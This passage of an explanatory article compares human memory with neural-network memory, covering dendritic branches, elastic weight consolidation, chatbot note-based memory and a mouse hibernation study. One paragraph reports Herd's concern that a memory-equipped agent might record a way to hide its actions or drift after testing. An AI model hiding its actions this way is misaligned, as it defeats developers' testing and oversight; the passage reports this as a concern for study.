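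In the two-key memory, such a mechanism must prevent interference both during learning and at retrieval. Suppose a neuron stores the first pair on one branch, with weights (1, 0), and the second on another, with weights (−0.6, −0.8). Learning the second pair doesn't change the first branch. But if the neuron simply adds the outputs of its branches, the cue k1 returns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 instead of 1. If each branch responds only when a cue overlaps with its own key by more than 0.8, k1 returns 1 and k2 returns −1, both correct. The nonlinear branches in Onasch's model make this kind of selectivity possible.

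The Transmitter notes that experiments have yet to confirm the mechanism. Parts of it have some support. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* cites a 2015 study of living animals in which learning different movements strengthened connections on different branches. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports recordings from the hippocampus in which dendrites were active independently of the rest of the neuron. Neither result shows that inhibition decides which branches learn. Technology Networks' *A Neural "Switchboard" Keeps Memories Organized* describes a mouse study in which about a quarter of the memory cells in the hippocampus served as shared hubs, apparently without mixing up the memories. So the brain doesn't seem to avoid interference just by giving each memory its own cells.

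Ordinary gradient descent can change any weight that affects the current error. A careless user might reason that people who learn Spanish don't forget their arithmetic, and so expect a model fine-tuned on Spanish to keep its arithmetic too. Developers can add some protection. One method from 2017, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

total loss = loss on the new task + penalty strength × sum of (importance × change²)

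In the two-key memory, only the first weight affects the answer to k1. If a strong penalty holds that weight at 1, learning the second pair can move only the second weight, which goes to −2. The cue k2 then returns 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and both associations are correct. Without the penalty, training on the second pair had spoiled the first. With many tasks, though, most weights may matter for at least one of them, leaving little room to learn more.

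### Systems that keep learning

Developers can add memory to a chatbot after its initial training. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares three ways of doing this with human memory. Software can summarise a task in progress and keep the summary in the context, which is like working memory. It can also save notes and fetch the relevant ones later, which is like episodic memory. Finally, developers can fine-tune the model on new information, which is like learning facts and skills.

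Saved notes are the cheapest of these to offer to large numbers of people. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT much better access to a user's earlier conversations, and readers of Herd's post discussed whether the company was adjusting the weights for each user. The writer Gwern concluded that it wasn't. Users found that the chatbot either reproduced a detail from an earlier session or showed no trace of it, as one would expect if the software were retrieving text. Fine-tuning would have produced vaguer recall, with traces of many recent sessions. Another reader pointed out that personal weights would tie each user to particular machines, whereas shared weights let a company send a request to any available machine.

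Some systems organise their notes more like the brain does. Salehjahromi and colleagues describe HippoRAG, which links information from many documents in a graph, so that a partial cue can lead from one document to another. The design follows a theory that the hippocampus indexes information stored elsewhere in the brain.

Systems whose weights change during use, such as Titans, have so far mostly been research projects. Another project, from April 2025, gave a video model layers that learn during use, and the model then produced new Tom and Jerry cartoons. Asking such a system a question changes its weights, so a tester would have to restore a saved copy after each test.

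A developer could also consolidate at intervals, collecting notes during the day and training the model on them at night. Merging adapters into the main weights, described earlier, is a step towards this. But further training can damage older abilities. Herd wrote in 2025 that pulling the weights towards a saved copy had "all but eliminated" this problem. In a later experiment by Luo and colleagues, though, this method preserved the model's old representations but not its old behaviour.

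Herd is mainly concerned that an agent with a memory can change after its developer has tested it. The agent might note where to file a report, which is harmless, but it might also record a way to hide its actions or a belief that agents like itself are a type of person. If a behaviour that training removed comes back in such an agent, a developer should first delete the notes and repeat the test. If the behaviour disappears again, the notes were responsible, and its return doesn't show whether the weights hold a latent trace.

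Several differences between human memory and a trained network are design choices. Companies keep weights fixed during use because that is cheaper and makes a model easier to test. A note stored outside the weights can carry its source and date more reliably than a person remembers them, and software can delete the note after a month or strengthen it whenever someone uses it. Blending many examples in shared weights is harder to avoid because it follows from how gradient descent works. Stored notes also don't give a model the experience of the events they record. Salehjahromi and colleagues use the term "lived episodic memory" only for memory of events that someone experienced, with their sights, places and emotions, and hold that language models have none.

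### An unsettled picture of the brain

Scientists' understanding of human memory is also changing. Neuroscientists have long believed that the brain keeps a memory by strengthening connections between neurons and enlarging dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions where one neuron receives signals from another. Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026) tested this in mice in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* by activating neurons that put the animals into a hibernation-like state.

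Before hibernating, some mice learned that a place meant a mild shock, and others learned where to find sugar pellets in a maze. According to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*, more than half of the synapses, or connections, in the hippocampus had disappeared within 24 hours. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) adds that neurons fired about 70% less often and that large spines were no less likely to disappear than small ones. Yet after two days of hibernation, the mice remembered what they had learned as well as mice that hadn't hibernated.

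The surviving connections included many in which one outgoing terminal touched several spines, and clusters of neighbouring synapses that belonged to the same memory. A second group of mice spent a long time under anaesthesia and received a substance that stops synapses from strengthening. They also lost many synapses, but their clusters broke up and their memories did not survive. Because the anaesthesia and the substance may have done other harm, the comparison doesn't prove that the clusters preserve the memory. Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the work, doesn't dispute that strengthening matters when a memory first forms.

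Sun, Aksitov and colleagues could discard the largest weight changes in a network and leave a memorised text mostly intact. The comparison with hibernation is limited because they chose which changes to discard by size, whereas hibernation removed spines of every size. Nobody has looked in a language model for anything like the clusters of spines that survived. Tanaka's team hopes to alter these clusters directly, which would test whether a mouse's memory depends on them.
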